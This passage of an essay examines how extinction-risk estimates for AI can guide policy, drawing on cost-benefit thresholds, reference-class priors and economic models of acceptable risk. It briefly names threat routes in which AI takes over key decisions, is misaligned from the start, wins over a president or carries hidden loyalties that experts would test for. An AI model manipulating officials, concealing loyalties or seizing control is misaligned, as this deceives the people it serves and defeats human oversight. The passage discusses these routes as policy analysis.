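Defenders of forecasting reply that a decision implies something about probability even if nobody states a number. Suppose a measure would cost the United States $10 billion and remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone in the country. Economists often value an American life at about $10 million, so the loss of 340 million people would count as $3,400 trillion. If p is the probability of that loss, the measure is worth its cost when

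$$p \times 0.1 \times \$3{,}400\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}$$

which means when p is above about 0.003%, or 1 in 34,000. A government that rejects the measure is acting as though the risk is lower than that, or as though the measure won't work. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% are both far above the threshold, so officials could approve the measure without deciding which group to believe.

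Narayanan and Kapoor consider this kind of calculation dangerous because, when the possible loss is enormous, even a tiny probability seems to justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development. They compare it to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The comparison is strongest when nobody can distinguish the probability from zero. In the example, though, the least reliable input may be the claim that the measure removes a tenth of the risk. If the measure instead made AI more dangerous, a higher P(doom) would strengthen the case against the measure.

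### What different analogies suggest

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to work out what prior forecasters would get if they used past cases anyway. A prior is a starting estimate that a forecaster then adjusts for the details of the case. For each analogy, he averaged several measures, giving less weight to those he found less convincing. These are his results for the 50 years after superhuman AGI arrives.

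| Analogy | What he measured | Lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly capable species, such as humans | Share of other species that die out because of it | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | Chance that such an invention causes human extinction | 0.6 to 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 to 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills 8 billion people | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
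| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioterrorism | Chance of human extinction | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combines the analogies in different ways and gets priors for extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6.

The estimates also depend on choices made within each analogy. No invention has yet caused human extinction, so the figure for inventions depends on how many he counts. For n inventions, his method gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1). That is about 6% for seven broad categories of invention and 0.6% for 81 separate inventions, close to the two ends of his range. For the species analogy, the average falls from 6.7% to 0.5% if he uses a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few large values. He calls the work rough, and some of the summary figures must be wrong. For example, his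 average for AI's future share of the economy, 30.5%, is below his lowest estimate, 34.3%.

His figures for control are much higher than those for extinction. He expects AGI to control between 5 and 60% of the resources now available to humans, and his averages fall between 16 and 26%. These are shares of resources, so a figure of 20% doesn't mean a 20% chance of a takeover.

Critics call this method "reference-class tennis" because each side can keep answering with new analogies. Freitas-Groff replies that some analogies are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which ones a high or low figure depends on. Someone who starts from what humans did to other animals should be more worried than someone who starts from asteroids. His lowest prior, 1 in 10,000, would still justify the $10 billion measure in the example. But a range that runs up to 1 in 6 is far too wide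 to settle whether to stop building AI.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Stopping would mean giving up whatever AI might have brought. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, models this choice. The Stanford economist supposes that AI makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as people use it, and that each year of use has a probability δ of killing everyone. Another year of use is worth the risk as long as

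$$\delta \, v(c) \le g, \qquad v(c) = \frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}$$

Here c is consumption per person, u(c) is the well-being it brings, and u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption. That makes v(c) the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side of the inequality is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. People should stop when the two are equal, at the level of consumption c* where

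$$v(c^*) = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000. Consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v, the ratio of the two, is now roughly 6. If AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and people should continue until v reaches 10.

How long that takes depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. The value of life then rises slowly, and people should use the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer. By then they will have accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit, and they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because g/δ is 5, which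 is already below 6.

Jones made up the two annual risks to show how the model works. In a second version, he replaces them with a one-time risk, taken when people first use the AI, and calculates the highest risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings if humanity survives | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year instead of 2% | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
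| 10% growth, and life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When well-being has a ceiling, unlimited wealth justifies only slightly more risk than fast growth does, but longer lives justify much more, because people would be risking years of life to gain years of life. Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If γ is 2 and AI brings unlimited consumption, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people then put more value on the future that extinction would destroy. But if AI also doubles life expectancy, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because later generations would live longer too.

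The model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people would think it is worse, and a planner who shared their view would accept less risk. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

### Risks that appear later

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, which they revised in April 2026, extend this approach to AI that seems safe at first. They build P(doom) from four probabilities:

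$$P(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

AI that can do all economically valuable work arrives with probability p₁ and then takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it isn't, there is a probability p₄ that nobody can correct its aims when circumstances change, so that it causes a disaster later.

Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a P(doom) of 19% and a 6% chance that AI takes over and remains friendly. In another example, Growiec and Prettner assume that the AI is certain to arrive and 80% likely to take over, and that each kind of failure is 10% likely. P(doom) is then 15%, but the chance of a friendly takeover is 65%. They think only a takeover would produce explosive growth, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. If they are right, similar values of P(doom) can go with very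 different chances of enormous wealth.

They then ask how much risk of immediate extinction a planner acting for all humanity should accept. With 30% growth after a takeover and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner should accept a risk of up to 45% if γ is 1, about 0.28% if it is 1.5 and about 0.001% if it is 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%.) If extinction were certain but delayed, a planner with a γ of 1.5 should accept it only if it was at least 196 years away. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

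The very low figures depend heavily on how much the planner values life today. The published results imply that current consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth no more than death. With a γ of 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. People that close to the maximum level of well-being have almost nothing to gain from growth. Using Jones's value of six and changing nothing else raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. At that value, the claim that almost no risk is acceptable no longer holds, though there may well still be a case for more safety research.

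### Do 2% and 17% call for different policies?

Whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17% affects the decision to build AI only when the highest acceptable risk falls between the two. In Jones's model, if AI brings 10% growth and γ is 2, that limit is 4.9%, so people should build the AI at 2% and refuse at 17%. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the limit is 29%, and they should build it at either estimate. With Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28%, they should refuse at either. People may disagree more about the limit than about the risk. Some think that both estimates call for much the same response, which is to make the risk hundreds of times smaller.

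Jones's planner can only choose whether to build the AI, but people who see little difference between 2% and 17% have a third option in mind, which is to make it safer first. They are right about cheap measures, since the $10 billion measure would easily be worth its cost at either figure. It would be worth paying up to $6.8 trillion for that measure at 2%, and up to about $58 trillion at 17%. A $20 trillion measure would therefore be worth its cost at 17% but not at 2%, so the figure starts to matter when a government considers very expensive steps, such as giving up most of AI's economic benefits for many years.

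### Different dangers need different measures

Officials also need to know what a measure would achieve, and they can't learn this from P(doom) alone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human supervision, points out that a 20% chance of an event gives a decision-maker little idea of whether a particular action would change that chance. The report is about when AGI will arrive, but the same problem applies to extinction forecasts. It recommends asking how a forecast would change under different policies and agreeing in advance which events should prompt a review, such as an AI system independently completing software projects that last several weeks.

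A government can use probabilities to compare two realistic policies, such as voluntary and compulsory safety tests, by asking forecasters to estimate the risk under each. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay concluded that probabilities are useless for AI because there is no baseline to compare a policy with. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid if nobody tries to deflect it, and then work out how much a deflection mission would help. AI companies already try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of selling them, so the reader saw no equivalent starting point. But a government rarely has to compare a policy with no effort at all.

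Which measures would help depends on the threat model. To guard against engineered pathogens, a government might require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and might stockpile protective equipment. DNA screening wouldn't stop an AI from winning over a president, so guarding against manipulation would take other measures, such as having independent experts test models for hidden loyalties and limiting what officials may delegate to AI. To reduce the risk of escalation between states, the government could set up a secure line between leaders, which the nuclear experts expected to cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by a quarter.

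Suppose two people both put the chance of a mass-death catastrophe at 10%. The first attributes 8 percentage points to pathogens and 2 to war between states, while the second attributes 2 to pathogens and 8 to war. A programme that halves the danger from pathogens would remove 4 points of risk by the first person's estimates and 1 point by the second's. A third person whose total is 5%, all of it from pathogens, would expect the programme to remove 2.5 points. The third person should therefore want the programme more than the second does, despite having half the P(doom).

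Some measures are worth having whatever P(doom) is. Protective equipment would help in a natural pandemic, and a secure line could prevent a war that has nothing to do with AI. Both fit Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to choose policies that are useful even if the risk from AI is negligible.

### What a usable estimate should state

An official can do much more with an estimate that has five parts. The figures here are invented.

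| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years because of AI |
| Date | By the end of 2050 |
| Conditions | AGI arrives by 2035, and governments pass no new laws on AI |
| Routes | 3 percentage points from engineered pathogens, 2 from war between states and 1 from an AI takeover, with each future counted once |
| Range | 6% overall, but anything from 1 to 15% seems reasonable |

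Someone who thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 0.1% and a 10% chance that it is 20% should act on the average, which is about 2%. The range from 0.1% to 20% also shows that research might change the estimate a great deal. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but argues that such averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

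Forecasters should also explain how they reached their numbers, as Narayanan and Kapoor ask, and repeat the estimate under at least one other policy. If compulsory DNA screening lowered the pathogen figure in the example from 3 percentage points to 1, an official could weigh that 2-point reduction against the cost of screening, and other experts could challenge the reasoning behind the estimate.
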